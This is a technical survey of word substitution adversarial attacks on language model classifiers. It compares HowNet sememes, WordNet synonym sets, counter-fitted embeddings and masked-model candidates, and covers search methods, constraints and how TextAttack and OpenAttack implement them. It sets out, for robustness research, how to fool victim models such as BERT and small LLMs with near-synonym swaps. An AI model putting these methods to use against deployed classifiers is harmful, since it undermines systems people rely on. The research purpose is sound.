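# Sememe-based word substitution in adversarial attacks on language models, compared with WordNet and embedding neighbours

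## Word substitution attacks and where replacement words come from

A word substitution attack starts from a text that a language model classifies correctly and replaces a few words with others of similar meaning until the model gives an answer that a human reader would call wrong. Researchers use such attacks mostly to measure how robust a model is, and sometimes to produce extra training data that makes it more robust. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of published attacks, includes an example with a sentiment classifier. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but when "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

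Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, a term from work on image classifiers, where an attacker changes many pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) states the image version as a minimisation problem: among all inputs x′ that the model labels differently from the original x, find the one with the smallest distance ‖x − x′‖. Pixel values are continuous, so the distance is easy to measure, and an attacker can use calculus to find which way to adjust each pixel. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot move a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. A reader who compares the two texts can also see every replacement, which is why Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language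 Adversarial Examples* that in language "all changes are perceptible".

Text therefore needs a different definition. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a changed text that fools the model and also satisfies constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The paper illustrates these constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters the meaning, "compares thee" is ungrammatical, and a version full of digits and stray letters strays too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it looks odd in a sonnet, so a reader might suspect tampering. Attackers choose how strictly to enforce each constraint, which is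 one reason published success rates are hard to compare.

Attackers can also change single characters or paraphrase whole sentences. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) points out that a spelling corrector can undo many character changes and that paraphrasing whole sentences often alters their meaning. Replacing words avoids the first problem but can still alter the meaning, depending on the replacements.

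### The stages of an attack

An attack first builds a candidate set for each word, containing the words that may replace it. It usually skips function words such as articles and prepositions.

The attack then applies constraints, which are automatic checks that reject unsuitable texts. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the common ones. An attack may set a minimum similarity between the numerical representations of the old and new words, or of the old and new sentences. It may also run a grammar checker. Many attacks require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one.

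Once the permitted replacements are known, the attack searches for a combination of them that changes the answer of the victim model, the model under attack. The simplest search is greedy. It tries every permitted single replacement, keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and repeats until the label changes or no replacements are left. A faster variant first deletes each word in turn to see how far the confidence falls, then replaces words in order, starting with the one whose deletion lowered it most. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the more successful ones. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced sememe-based substitution to this field, used another population method, particle swarm optimisation.

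None of these searches needs access to the victim model's internals. Alzantot and colleagues assume what they call black-box access, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predictions and their confidence scores. Zang and colleagues use the term in the same way. More recent authors define it more strictly. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) call access to confidence scores "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the final answer, because commercial language models typically return text without probabilities. A greedy search depends on confidence scores, so they asked the model how confident it was and used its reply as the missing score.

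### Four sources of candidates

HowNet, a Chinese and English lexical knowledge base, describes each sense of a word with labels from a fixed inventory of about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. The attack by Zang and colleagues replaces a word with candidates that have a sense with the same sememe labels. WordNet, an English lexical database, groups words into synonym sets, one for each sense. PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its candidates from those sets.

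The other two sources derive from statistics over large amounts of text. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The candidates are a word's nearest neighbours. Alzantot and colleagues took them from counter-fitted embeddings, which are vectors adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The widely used attack TextFooler does the same. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from its context, and attacks such as BERT-Attack and BAE use the model's top predictions as candidates. These words tend to fit the sentence but can change its meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences.

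The sources also differ in what sets the number of replacement words. In a lexical knowledge base, the editors' annotations determine how many replacements a word has, and some words have none. An embedding space or a masked language model will supply as many as the attacker asks for, but the replacements get worse as the list grows, so the attacker has to set a cut-off.

### The size of the search space

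The length of the candidate sets matters more than it might seem, because replacements combine. Suppose a text has W replaceable words with T candidates each. Every word can stay as it is or give way to one of its candidates, which makes T + 1 options per word and (T + 1)^W texts in all. Subtracting the original leaves the formula that Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give for the number of altered texts:

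(T + 1)^W − 1

On short sentences from film reviews, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.08 candidate replacements per word from WordNet and 10.97 from HowNet. In a sentence with eight replaceable words, three candidates for each word give 4^8 = 65,536 possible texts, including the original, and eleven give 12^8 = 429,981,696. With eleven candidates instead of three, each candidate set is less than four times as large, but there are 6,561 times as many possible texts.

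The search space includes only texts that can be built from the candidate sets and that also pass the constraints, so it is smaller than the formula suggests. In one of their two tasks, Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most a quarter of the words. In the eight-word sentence, that limit is two words, which leaves 276 altered texts with three candidates per word and 3,476 with eleven. The larger candidate sets still give the attacker more than twelve times as many texts to try.

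When the search space is large, an attack tries only a fraction of the possibilities. Yoo and colleagues ran a greedy search against BERT on short sentences, and a successful attack took an average of 77 queries with HowNet candidates and 19 with WordNet candidates. Both figures come from constrained runs, but the sentence-similarity check differed between the two candidate sources.

Yoo and colleagues argue that a larger search space amounts to a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. More texts count as valid, so the search is more likely to find one that fools the victim model. This matters for every comparison between HowNet and other sources of replacement words. When an attack with a new source reports a higher attack success rate (the share of attacked texts for which it finds a version that the victim gets wrong), the source may have supplied better words or simply more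 of them. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so someone has to check whether the changed texts still deserve their original labels. What that check involves depends on the task.

### Two tasks

Most of the experiments concern sentiment classification or natural language inference. In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text, typically a film review, is positive or negative. Zang and colleagues used reviews from IMDB, which average 234 words, and from SST-2, which average 17. The attacker therefore has many more places to make a change in a typical IMDB review.

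In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard dataset, SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Attackers generally change only the hypothesis, which averages about eight words.

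### Same label, different meaning

An attack should leave the correct answer unchanged. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls this requirement label preservation, and Zang and colleagues call it validity. They give the example of an attack on a model that identifies gender. If the attacker changes "she" to "he" and the model changes its answer, the attack fails this requirement because the model's new answer is correct. Meaning preservation, which requires the new text to mean the same as the original, is usually stricter.

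HowNet offers "cheese" as a replacement for "pie". In a review complaining that the heroine does nothing but eat pie, this substitution changes what the sentence reports, but the sentiment stays negative. The same substitution can change the correct label in an inference task. The premise "A woman is eating a slice of pie" entails the hypothesis "A woman is eating pie". If "cheese" replaces "pie" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event.

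Pie and cheese are co-hyponyms, different members of one category, and swaps of this kind have been studied in their own right. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI and made hypotheses by replacing a single word, for example "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Human annotators judged 7,164 of the resulting 8,193 pairs to be contradictions. Models of the time did much worse on these pairs than on the ordinary test set, and they often missed contradictions between words with similar vectors. That test counts a model as correct when it recognises that the label has changed, whereas the scoring of word substitution attacks normally assumes that the label has stayed the same, so a model that correctly moves from entailment to contradiction is counted as fooled. A source that offers many co-hyponyms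 can therefore raise the measured success rate on inference without exposing any error in the victim model.

Many replacements do pass on both counts. Alzantot and colleagues changed "runner" to "racer" in a hypothesis about someone heading for the finish line, and the victim model wrongly switched its prediction from entailment to contradiction. The problem is also not limited to HowNet. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) show an embedding-based attack changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report, which keeps the topic but makes the date wrong. They add that proper nouns get similar vectors because writers use them in similar ways, but that this does not make them interchangeable.

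Occasionally a substitution can also preserve a passage's meaning but change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues observe in their paper on reevaluating adversarial examples that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could change the answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Such cases hardly matter for sentiment and inference tasks.

### The victim models

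Most studies that compare sources of replacement words use BiLSTM and BERT as victim models. A BiLSTM is a recurrent neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions. BERT is a transformer, trained first to predict hidden words and then adapted to a task with labelled examples. Because it can predict hidden words, BERT is also used as a source of replacement candidates. On unaltered test texts, Zang and colleagues' BiLSTM was right 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the dataset, and their BERT about 90%.

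These models date from 2018 to 2020, so a 90% success rate against BERT can't be used to estimate how well the same attack would work on a current large language model. Researchers still use the old models as victims, partly because querying them thousands of times takes little compute. Singh and colleagues, for example, attacked BERT and two older kinds of network in a paper of June 2026. Word substitutions can also work against newer models. Formento and colleagues used them successfully against Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which have billions of parameters but are small by present standards. The older experiments are still useful for comparing sources of replacement words. When two sources are tested on the same victim model with the same search and constraints, we can learn something about the sources from the difference in their results, even if the absolute numbers are out of date.

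## How HowNet and WordNet supply replacement words

HowNet and WordNet are both hand-built and list each sense of a word separately. HowNet defines a sense by its sememes, whereas WordNet defines it by the words that share it.

### Sememes and HowNet

*OpenHowNet* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of the sememe to a 1926 article by the linguist Leonard Bloomfield. In its example, the meaning of "man" combines human, male and adult, and the meaning of "boy" combines human, male and child. Some linguists believe that a limited set of sememes can compose the meaning of every word. Nobody can observe such a set directly in a language, so people have to decide which sememes to include and which ones each word needs.

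Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong built HowNet in the 1990s and published the first version in 1999. They analysed the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters, then merged and filtered the results into an inventory of sememes, which they could still adjust as they annotated words. According to Qi and colleagues, the January 2019 version has 2,187 sememes and 229,767 senses, and covers 127,266 Chinese and 104,025 English words.

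The sememes form a taxonomy with seven types at the top: thing, part, attribute, time, space, attribute value and event. The distinctions can be fine at lower levels. THUNLP's *OpenHowNet*, a Tsinghua University research group's documentation for its HowNet software, shows "loud", "shrill", "hoarse" and "silent" as separate sememes under a broader one for sound volume.

Each entry describes one sense. The entry for "forgive" pairs the English verb with a Chinese one, marks it as expressing a positive feeling, and defines it with a single sememe of the same name:

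`{forgive|原谅}`

Other senses need several sememes. *Sememe Prediction*, a 2018 paper on annotating new words automatically, puts the maximum at eight. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives the example of "ironsmith", whose entry consists of "human" modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial".

"Apple" has four senses: the fruit, the tree, the computer and the phone. HowNet defines the fruit as `{fruit|水果}` and nothing more. Its definition of the computer is much longer:

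`{computer|电脑:modifier={PatternValue|样式值:CoEvent={able|能:scope={bring|携带:patient={$}}}}{SpeBrand|特定牌子}}`

This entry describes a computer of a specific brand that people can carry around. Terms such as "modifier", "scope" and "patient" name relations between sememes, and HowNet calls these relations dynamic roles. In linguistics, a "patient" is the thing that an action affects. The dollar sign refers back to the computer, so the computer is the thing that someone carries. Each relation places one sememe below another, so an entry forms a tree.

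### The matching rule

Zang and colleagues reason that a word's sememes should accurately depict its meaning, so words with the same sememes should have the same meaning and can replace each other. *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (2022) makes the same assumption about senses. For words with several senses, Zang and colleagues require only that one sense of the original word has the same sememe annotation as one sense of the replacement.

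In the sentence "She picked two apples", the attack leaves "she" alone because it replaces only content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It identifies "apples" as a noun and reduces it to "apple" to improve the chance of finding matches. It then looks up every sense of "apple" and collects the other nouns that have at least one sense with an identical annotation. "Pear" qualifies if HowNet describes it, like "apple", as a fruit and nothing more. Finally, the attack inflects the replacement to fit the sentence, which gives "She picked two pears".

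In their experiments, Zang and colleagues also removed any candidate that was missing from the vocabulary, so an attack may have fewer candidates to choose from than HowNet supplies.

The phrase "same sememe annotations" does not specify whether the relations between sememes must also match. The OpenHowNet software can return an entry either as a tree or as a plain set of sememes. OpenAttack, a toolkit of text attacks, uses the plain sets in its Chinese HowNet code, so it ignores the relations. It accepts a replacement word if any of that word's sets equals any of the original word's sets. The original attack probably worked in the same way, since Zang and Yang list OpenHowNet as a requirement for its published code, *SememePSO-Attack*. The same simplification is used outside adversarial attacks. *Sememe Prediction* (2018) also ignores the specific relations, as did most earlier work.

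Without the relations, senses that differ in their full entries can become identical. Suppose HowNet described an employer as a human who employs someone and an employee as a human whom someone employs. The two trees would differ because "human" would have a different role in each. As sets, both would be {human, employ}, so the rule would allow "employer" to replace "employee".

### What the rule implies

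The notation σ(s) means the set of sememes that describes a sense s. Two senses s and t match when σ(s) = σ(t). Matching is an equivalence relation because every sense matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u. Every annotated sense in HowNet therefore belongs to exactly one class of matching senses.

Words are different, because one word can have senses in several classes. The candidate set of a word w is

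C(w) = {v ≠ w : σ(s) = σ(t) for some sense s of w and some sense t of v}

and in practice the part-of-speech check then removes some of these words. A match between words still holds in both directions, so if "pear" can replace "apple", "apple" can replace "pear". But it no longer carries over from one pair to the next. The entries for "apple" show why.

| Sense of "apple" | Sememes, as a plain set | Words with a matching or equivalent sense |
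|---|---|---|
| fruit | fruit | pear |
| tree | tree, reproduce, fruit | Malus pumila, orchard apple tree |
| computer | computer, SpeBrand, PatternValue, able, bring | IBM, Dell, Toshiba, Lenovo, Sony |

For the tree sense, THUNLP prints the sememe sets of all three terms, and they are identical. For the fruit and computer senses, the Chinese entries have a similarity score of 1.0. Equal sets are the most likely explanation, but the score comes from a different calculation and does not prove that they are equal. If the sets are equal, "pear" matches "apple" and "apple" matches "IBM", although "pear" and "IBM" have nothing in common.

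An attack that replaced words repeatedly could thus move from "pear" to "apple" to "IBM". The search by Zang and colleagues prevents this because the options at each position are always the original word and that word's own candidates. But if the original text contains "apple", a single replacement can go wrong. The candidate set combines the classes for all senses of "apple", so even in a sentence about picking apples, it includes the names of computer makers as well as "pear". A word with more senses tends to have more candidates, and most of the extra ones belong to senses that the sentence does not use.

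The rule also doesn't rank candidates, because two senses either match or they don't. In a class of n words, each word has the other n − 1 as candidates. An attacker who wants only the closest few needs another measure to choose them.

### Why identical annotations do not guarantee synonyms

Words with identical sememes have identical meanings only if the annotation captures everything that distinguishes the sense from others. `{fruit}` records only the category, so any other fruit with the same entry can replace "apple", even though a pear, for example, is not an apple. The computer entry is longer but has the same gap, because "SpeBrand" records that the computer has a specific brand but not which one. Incomplete annotation is also the most plausible reason why "cheese" can replace "pie".

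HowNet has enough sememes for its editors to describe words in more detail than their category. Its 2,187 sememes could form 2,390,391 pairs, more than ten times the number of senses in the database, and about 1.7 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations would make no sense as descriptions, but so many are possible that the coarse classes probably come mainly from decisions about how much detail to record. Knowing that an apple is a fruit is enough for many uses of a knowledge base, but a word substitution attack needs more detail.

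HowNet's entries vary in detail. "Forgive" has its own sememe, so any other verb annotated with it is likely to be a near-synonym. "Loud" and "silent" also have separate sememes, which should prevent either word from being offered as a substitute for the other, as long as their entries use these sememes and not the broader one for sound volume. Zang and colleagues argue that their method avoids antonyms and words that are related but not similar, both of which embeddings can produce as candidates. HowNet's structure gives some support to the claim about antonyms, but the claim about related words is hard to reconcile with "apple" and "pear", or with "Dell" and "IBM".

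HowNet already contains some information that could improve the lists. Its editors marked certain senses as positive or negative, and an attack on a sentiment classifier could use these marks to reject candidates with the opposite sentiment, but the matching rule uses only sememes and part of speech. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser rule that accepts words sharing at least one sememe with the original, and pools these words with candidates from WordNet.

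### Synonym sets in WordNet

WordNet has about 117,000 synonym sets, according to Yang and colleagues, and its editors wrote a short definition for each. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to a Python library that many researchers use to read WordNet, lists the synonyms of "car" in five groups, one for each sense. A car on the road can be an "automobile", "auto", "motorcar" or "machine", and a car on rails can be a "railcar", "railway car" or "railroad car". The other three groups have one member each: "cable car", "elevator car" and "gondola".

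The guide keeps the five groups apart because, it explains, "these different senses are not mutual synonyms".

The PWWS attack merges them. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, define the candidate set L of a word as all of its synonyms in WordNet. If L is empty, the attack skips the word. Otherwise, it selects the candidate w′ in L that maximises

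P(y | x) − P(y | x′)

where x is the original text, x′ is the text with w′ in place of the original word, and P(y | x) is the victim model's confidence in the correct label y. The formula measures only the damage to the model's confidence. If "gondola" lowers it more than "automobile" does, the attack selects "gondola", even in a sentence about a car on a motorway.

PWWS has a separate rule for the names of people, places and organisations, because WordNet offers few substitutes for them. It searches the dataset for names of the same type that never occur in texts with the correct label, and adds the most frequent one to the candidate set. In a sports story, for example, it could replace a city's name with the most frequent place name that never occurs in the sports texts. Ren and colleagues describe the resulting change in meaning as slight, but the story now reports an event in a different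 place. Some of PWWS's candidates therefore don't come from WordNet, which matters when a comparison uses the full attack to represent WordNet.

WordNet candidates otherwise work the same way as HowNet candidates. Two senses match if they are in the same synonym set, which is again an equivalence relation, and two words match if any of their senses do. "Automobile" matches "car" and "car" matches "gondola", but "automobile" does not match "gondola". The two resources differ in how finely their editors divided the senses. WordNet puts apples and pears in separate synonym sets and links both to a broader set for edible fruit, whereas HowNet's annotation of the apple records only the broader category.

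Those links between sets make it possible to measure how far apart two senses are. One measure in NLTK counts the steps between them in the hierarchy of categories. A sense has a similarity of 1 to itself, while dogs and cats, whose nearest common category is "carnivore", have a similarity of about 0.2. PWWS does not use this structure and treats every synonym as equally close to the original.

Narrow synonym sets leave many words with few candidates. "Pie" has no synonyms in WordNet, and Zang and colleagues note that the same is true of many proper nouns. NLTK lists seven noun senses for "dog", but the set for the animal contains only "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris", so it offers no single-word replacement. The single-word nouns that WordNet does offer all come from other senses and would be wrong in an ordinary sentence about a dog. They include "cad" (a dishonourable man),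 "frank" (a sausage), "pawl" (a catch that stops a wheel from turning backwards) and "andiron" (a metal support for logs in a fireplace).

A synonym from the right sense can still change what a sentence means. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the attack changes "funny" to "laughable" in a review that says a film "was funny as hell". The victim model's rating of the review moves from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75% confidence. WordNet puts the two words in one set, for things that provoke laughter, but "laughable" is usually an insult when applied to a film. The rest of the review still recommends the film, so the correct label is probably still positive, but the changed sentence alone would give a reader some reason to agree with the model.

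### Choosing the right sense

Neither rule takes into account which sense of the word the sentence uses. A part-of-speech check helps somewhat by preventing "chase", a synonym of the verb "to dog", from replacing the noun "dog", but it can't distinguish the animal sense from the sausage sense, because both are nouns. Chiang and Lee later counted how often attacks make such wrong-sense replacements.

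Researchers call the missing step word sense disambiguation, and one existing method would suit HowNet especially well. *Try to Substitute* proposes using a masked language model to find the sense of a Chinese word, and *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* describes how the method works. For each sense of the word, the method collects other words that have a sense with the same sememes. The language model scores how well each of these words fits the sentence, and the average is the score for that sense.

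The same matching rule can also help identify which sense of a word is intended. In "She picked two apples", "pears" should fit far better than "IBM" or "Dell", which would indicate the fruit sense. An attack could make this check first and then use only the candidates for that sense. This would require a second model, which would sometimes choose the wrong sense. The check also would not help with coarse annotations, because "pear" belongs to the same class as the fruit sense of "apple" and would remain a candidate.

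### How TextAttack and OpenAttack implement the rules

Researchers can run both kinds of attack with existing toolkits. These toolkits only partly follow the published rules, and the differences change which words an attack can use.

TextAttack downloads a ready-made list of candidates for each word and part of speech, `word_candidates_sense.pkl`, and uses it instead of consulting HowNet during an attack. The code converts the word to lower case, looks up the list for its part of speech, removes phrases and restores the capital letters. A word that is not in the file has no candidates. Because the lookup returns only the candidates, users cannot see which sense produced each one, and they have to build a new file if they want a stricter matching rule. OpenAttack also reads a ready-made dictionary for English but uses HowNet directly for Chinese, according to its *Substitutes API*.

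TextAttack's recipe, or preset configuration, for the attack by Zang and colleagues also differs from the original in ways beyond the supply of replacement words. It uses the same search, with a population of 60 and at most 20 rounds. It does not allow changes to function words, second changes to the same word or, in inference tasks, changes to the premise. It sets no minimum similarity between the old and new texts, and it omits the original experiments' rule of discarding texts with more than 25% of their words changed. It also counts any wrong answer as a success, whereas the original required a particular wrong label. This makes success easier in inference tasks, which have three labels, so success rates from the recipe and the paper are not directly comparable.

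The Chinese HowNet code in OpenAttack applies the part-of-speech rule by checking only whether any entry for a candidate word has the required part of speech. A candidate with a noun sense can therefore replace a noun even if the sense with the matching sememes is a verb.

A word either matches or doesn't, but the same code also gives each candidate a distance, which decides which ones remain when a user limits their number. The code counts the matching pairs of entries, divides by the number of entries for the original word and subtracts the result from 1, so a lower number means a closer word. The distance therefore depends on how often HowNet repeats an entry. The Chinese word for "apple" has six entries, three of which describe the tree with identical sememes. A word that matches only the single fruit entry gets a distance of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A word with one matching tree entry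 matches all three and gets 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, so it ranks as closer. With three such entries, it would form nine pairs and get a distance of −0.5, outside the range of 0 to 1 that OpenAttack documents.

The two toolkits also produce different lists from WordNet. TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet* combines the synonym sets for every part of speech and drops phrases. For the noun "dog", its list therefore includes the verb "chase", unless the attack adds a separate part-of-speech constraint. OpenAttack filters by part of speech but shortens each phrase to its first word, so "domestic dog" becomes "domestic". Applied to the synonyms of "car", the two programs give these results:

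| Toolkit | Candidates for the noun "car" |
|---|---|
| TextAttack | auto, automobile, machine, motorcar, railcar, gondola |
| OpenAttack | the same six, plus railroad, railway, elevator and cable |

OpenAttack assigns every WordNet synonym a distance of 1, which means least similar on the toolkit's scale. The value is a placeholder because the synonym sets contain no information for ranking their words. The toolkit's Chinese WordNet code uses the same value.

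The methods also differ in how they handle inflection. NLTK reduces "denied" to "deny" before it searches WordNet, which returns base forms, and neither toolkit's WordNet code inflects the results. Both programs remove the original word from its own list, but they compare spellings, so "deny" stays on the list for "denied". An attack can then turn "She denied it" into "She deny it" and treat this as a synonym substitution. Zang and colleagues inflect their replacements to avoid such mistakes. If their HowNet method produced fewer grammatical errors than either toolkit's WordNet code, part of the difference would come from inflection, not from the choice of knowledge base.

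## How embeddings and language models supply replacement words

Embeddings and masked language models get their candidates from ordinary text rather than from hand-written descriptions of what words mean. Both rely on the distributional hypothesis, which assumes that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This is often true, but words with different meanings can also share contexts, so a method that uses only context will suggest those words too.

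### Why opposites and related words become neighbours

GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, derives each word's vector from how often other words occur near it. Two words that occur near the same other words get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

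Opposites appear in similar contexts, so embeddings place them close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Nothing else in the two sentences shows that the adjectives are opposites. Related words also end up close together. A text that contains "British" is likely to mention England, although "England" can't replace "British" in a sentence.

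Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, before and after they adjusted the vectors:

| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
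| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The adjustment removed opposites from the neighbours of "east" and "expensive". It helped less with "British", whose new neighbours relate to Britain but mostly can't replace the adjective.

### Counter-fitting

The method behind the right-hand column starts from finished vectors and a list of word pairs, some marked as synonyms and some as antonyms. It defines the distance between two vectors as

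d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

and moves the vectors to make the sum of three costs as small as possible. With primes for the adjusted vectors and the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues chose, the costs are:

- **Antonyms:** max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)), summed over all antonym pairs
- **Synonyms:** d(u′, w′), summed over all synonym pairs
- **Original neighbourhoods:** max(0, d(v′, x′) − d(v, x)), summed over all pairs that were close neighbours at the start

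If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.7, their distance is 0.3. As antonyms, they incur a penalty of 0.7, which falls to zero once their vectors are at right angles. The penalty for a synonym pair reaches zero only when its vectors point in the same direction. The neighbourhood penalty applies to words that began within a distance of 0.2 of each other, and it keeps the other two penalties from distorting the rest of the information in the vectors. All three penalties have equal weight, and a full run takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

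The neighbourhood cost penalises old neighbours only when they drift apart, so co-hyponyms such as two days of the week tend to remain neighbours unless some listed pair pushes them apart, directly or through other words. This helps to explain how an embedding-based attack could change "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in the news report that Singh and colleagues describe.

Mrkšić and colleagues also compared another set of vectors, Paragram, with human similarity ratings and examined the worst errors. The vectors for eight word pairs were much too close. Counter-fitting corrected four of these pairs, including "sunset" and "sunrise", and "north" and "south", but not "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". Nine other pairs were too far apart, and counter-fitting corrected four of them. Five of the eight corrected pairs were not on the lists, so moving the listed words had also moved others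 into better positions.

### The dictionary inside the embeddings

Mrkšić and colleagues took antonym pairs from WordNet and PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, but chose to take synonym pairs only from PPDB. This gave them 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, the most frequent in a collection of film and television subtitles. That is less than one synonym pair per word on average, and at least 65% of the words have no listed antonym. For many words, the original text statistics and the indirect effects of other pairs still determine the neighbours.

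PPDB's makers extracted it automatically from translated texts, treating two English phrases as paraphrases if they correspond to the same foreign phrase. The results are uneven. *Paraphrase-Supervised Models of Compositionality* (2018) cites the useful pair "young people" and "youth" alongside the redundant "the ceasefire" and "ceasefire". For *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015) had people rate 3,000 pairs of phrases from an earlier release on a scale from 1 to 5. About 28% averaged below 3, the score for phrases with some overlap in meaning. Counter-fitting uses only single words that PPDB labels as equivalent, and these pairs are probably more accurate than that sample.

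WordNet contributed more than one might expect from its share of the pairs. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between GloVe and the human ratings was 0.41. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52, PPDB's synonyms alone to 0.46, and all the pairs together to 0.58. For Paragram vectors, all the pairs together raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.74, as did WordNet's antonyms alone.

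The Paragram version draws on lexical knowledge twice, because Wieting and colleagues had already trained those vectors on word pairs from PPDB before they were counter-fitted. Mrkšić distributes this version ready-made with the code, and TextFooler probably uses it, since its vectors were chosen for their leading results on SimLex-999. Later papers, including Chiang and Lee's, nevertheless call TextFooler's vectors counter-fitted GloVe.

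Counter-fitted embeddings rely partly on WordNet's editors to determine which words are kept apart, so an experiment that compares them with WordNet is not comparing pure text statistics with a dictionary. If an attack using these embeddings offers few opposites, that is largely because of the antonym lists. Counter-fitting is also harder to apply in languages with few lexical resources, because it needs such lists. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* proposes a classifier that sorts Turkish word pairs into synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms. Counter-fitting has no separate category for co-hyponyms.

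### From neighbours to candidates

Attacks differ in how many of a word's neighbours they accept. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest words in counter-fitted GloVe vectors and discard any more than 0.5 away in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. A language model then scores how well each remaining word fits the surrounding text, and the attack keeps the best four. From these it picks the word that most raises the victim model's confidence in the wrong label the attack is targeting.

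The limit of four explains why Zang and colleagues counted an average of only 3.27 candidates per word from this method on short film reviews. The method is also more likely to change words that have many close neighbours. In one review, it replaced "kids" with "youngsters" and "terrible acting" with "horrific acting".

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, starts with up to 50 embedding neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. It removes words with a different part of speech, then puts each remaining word into the sentence and compares the old and new sentences using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a single vector. It discards candidates that lower the sentence similarity too far. If any of the rest fool the victim model, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentences most similar.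 Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues say they chose 50 words and a cosine limit of 0.7 to balance variety and similarity of meaning. However, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) and Chiang and Lee both give the limit as 0.5. The limits vary widely even among attacks that use counter-fitted vectors. Chiang and Lee's list of these attacks includes TextFooler-Adj, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, and A2T, which is meant for producing training data.

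| Attack | Nearest words considered | Minimum cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 | about 0.88 |
| A2T | 20 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler, in its original paper | 50 | 0.7 |
| TextFooler, in the two later papers | 50 | 0.5 |
| TextFooler-Adj | 50 | 0.9 |

The cosine figure for Alzantot and colleagues is converted from a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, w), so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The comparison is rough because the attacks may not all start from the same vectors, but a result for "embeddings" depends a good deal on the limits the experiment used. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits of Alzantot and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often and kept the correct label less often.

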